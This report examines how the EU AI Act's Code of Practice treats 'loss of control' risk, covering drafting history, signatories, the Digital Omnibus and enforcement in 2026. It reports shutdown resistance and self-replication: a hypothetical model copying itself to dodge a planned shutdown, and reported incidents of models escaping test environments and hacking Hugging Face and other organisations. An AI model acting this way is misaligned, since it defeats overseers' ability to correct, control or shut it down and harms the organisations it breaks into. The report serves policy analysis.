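The second draft includes the criteria the experts used to choose the risks. Some came from the Act's definition of systemic risk, and others concerned how fast harm could occur and whether anyone could reverse it. They also considered whether developers could assess a risk at the level of the model, and whether major international documents recognised it. The sources they cited included the G7's Hiroshima code, an international scientific report on AI safety, and work by the OECD and the United Nations. The item on self-replication in Recital 110 was copied from the Hiroshima code, so its appearance in that code is not independent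 support for including the risk.

In a note added to the draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the code, and suggested that the list of risks might belong in official guidelines instead. The concern was reasonable, because a voluntary document cannot settle what a legal term means, but the list stayed in the code.

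In the third draft, from March 2025, the experts removed large-scale discrimination from the compulsory level. That left the four risks in the final code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The final code defines loss of control as the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment with human intent or values and self-replication as possible causes, along with deception, self-improvement, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking. Recital 110 had listed control problems and self-replication separately without explaining how they were related. The definition also restores much of what Parliament had wanted from "corrigibility" in June 2023, since people can correct a model that they can modify and shut down.

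| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | Six | Five | Four |
| Name of the control risk | Loss of control | Loss of human oversight | Loss of control |
| Self-replication | A dangerous capability | A capability to consider in the analysis | A possible cause of loss of control |
| Misalignment | A dangerous propensity | A propensity to consider in the analysis | A possible cause of loss of control |
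| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Not on the compulsory list |

### The objection about fundamental rights

Critics complained that the experts had made risks to fundamental rights optional while keeping extreme risks compulsory. Several members of Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act made this objection to the Commission in March 2025, when writing about the third draft. It fits that draft better than the second, from December 2024, which would still have required signatories to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk and to consider privacy and surveillance.

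The experts had explained the two levels in a note to the second draft. They wanted to identify the risks signatories should start with, while allowing "significant flexibility" to add others as they became better understood. Their criteria also offer a legal defence, because a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. An old and fairly weak model can give discriminatory advice on job applicants or produce fake intimate images, so these harms are not specific to the most advanced models.

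The legal defence is fairly strong, but a provider could also use it to argue for excluding self-replication if small models learn to copy themselves reliably. Recital 110 doesn't help the experts much here, since the legislators listed bias and privacy alongside self-replication without ranking them.

The final code partly met the objection. Besides the four compulsory risks, signatories must follow a structured process to identify others, and they must consider risks to fundamental rights as part of it. But each company still decides whether a particular risk, such as one to privacy, is systemic for its model. The Commission does not seem to regard such risks as optional. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission said that providers of the most advanced models must address threats to fundamental rights as well as cybersecurity, harmful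 manipulation and loss of human control.

### What a signatory must do about loss of control

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) contains ten commitments on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. Suppose a company that has signed the code wants to release a model that writes and runs software on customers' servers. It would deal with loss of control roughly as follows:

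1. The company writes a framework describing how it manages systemic risks, and notifies the AI Office of it.
2. It identifies the systemic risks of the model. Loss of control is always one of them, so the company cannot leave it out because it thinks it unlikely.
3. It develops scenarios for each risk. In one, a customer tells the model to keep a service running, and the model treats a planned shutdown as a fault and starts a copy of itself on another server.
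4. It analyses the risk, using existing research and its own tests of the model, and estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be. It continues to monitor the model after release.
5. It sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and decides whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model.
6. It puts safeguards in place, for example by blocking the model's access to servers outside the customer's network, and protects the model against theft and unauthorised release.
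7. It sends the AI Office a report on the model and its risks before release, and keeps the report up to date.

The company must also make particular people responsible for the risk, give them enough resources, and report serious incidents. It publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only where necessary, so outsiders may see much less than the AI Office does.

Companies have the most freedom in setting the acceptance criteria. Suppose this company accepts the model if it never copies itself unasked in 1,000 test runs, and the model passes. By a common statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. If customers ran the model a million times a day under similar conditions, up to about 3,000 unrequested copies a day would be consistent with the test result. The company would need far more tests, or a safeguard that works even when the model tries to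 copy itself.

In the second draft, the experts wanted companies to define levels of risk on a scale that allowed comparison between companies, where possible. Without such a scale, two companies could get the same test results and reach opposite decisions, and both could say they had followed their own criteria.

The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. This reasoning is weaker for self-replication, because a less capable model that escapes from a company's servers would still be hard to switch off. The company would still have to address that risk under the commitment on safety safeguards, which has no such exemption.

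Several of the commitments cover the model's whole life, including its development, so signatories have promised to do some work before release, when it is unclear how far the Act's own duties apply. But following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so a company could complete all seven steps and still fail to persuade the Commission that it had done enough.

### Who signed and who refused

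The Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025. It included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the European companies that had lobbied hardest against binding rules for models in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developers were on the list.

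xAI's choice is revealing because the safety chapter contains the commitments on loss of control. The company accepted these but objected to other parts of the code, especially those on copyright. The governments' last objections to the Act's rules for models had similarly concerned copyright and the compute threshold, not the risks in Recital 110. Signing may also have been easy because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety frameworks of their own. In July 2026 OpenAI described how its existing practices matched the code, as Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported.

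Meta still has the same duties as the signatories, but has to show in some other way that it meets them. The AI Office can therefore ask Meta how it assesses loss of control, though it cannot hold the company to the code's definition.

This code is separate from the one on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

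The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, leaves Recital 110 and the duties for models with systemic risk unchanged. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the European Union circulated the text the next day. The package amends no recitals, and its only change to the rules for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 56 is to Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

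Under the old paragraph, the Commission could formally approve a code through an implementing act. It now has to publish an assessment of whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The legislators explained that formal approval was unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Spanish presidency's draft of November 2023 would have given such a presumption to companies that followed an approved code, so signatories of the actual code get less legal protection than that draft offered.

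The largest change delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change. The duties for these models, which were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, therefore became enforceable more than a year before the high-risk rules that were central to that proposal.

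The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and AI used by the police or banks. For the systems it supervises, the office can inspect a company's premises in the EU and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

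If OpenAI sells a coding agent built on its own model, the AI Office can now examine both the model and the access the agent gives it to other computers. But if another company builds an agent on OpenAI's model, national authorities usually supervise the agent.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models had to comply with the Act from August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise them for another year. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, obtain access to it and order corrective measures.

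Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In the Omnibus, legislators wrote that the office must have adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure, but they did not specify a number of staff.

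The first major incident happened before the Commission had its enforcement powers. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to Gao.

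On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office expected companies to have already checked whether their models posed systemic risk, prepared their documents, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

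The office also opened complaint channels for the public, companies that build on general-purpose models, and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel is probably the most useful for detecting loss of control, since a model can misbehave in a company's internal tests for months without any customer noticing.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. A recall would seriously penalise a company, but it might do little about a model that had already copied itself.

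By 14 October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The article raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

The answer may depend on whether the models were already on the EU market. If they were, the duties in Article 55 applied to them, and what happened in a later test is evidence of risks the company should have assessed. If they were not, the case would depend on how far the Act's duties apply before release, which is unsettled.

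The Commission can also ask both companies whether they have kept their promise in the code to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life. But breaking that promise is not in itself a breach of the Act, so a fine for failing to control a model would still have to be based on Article 55.
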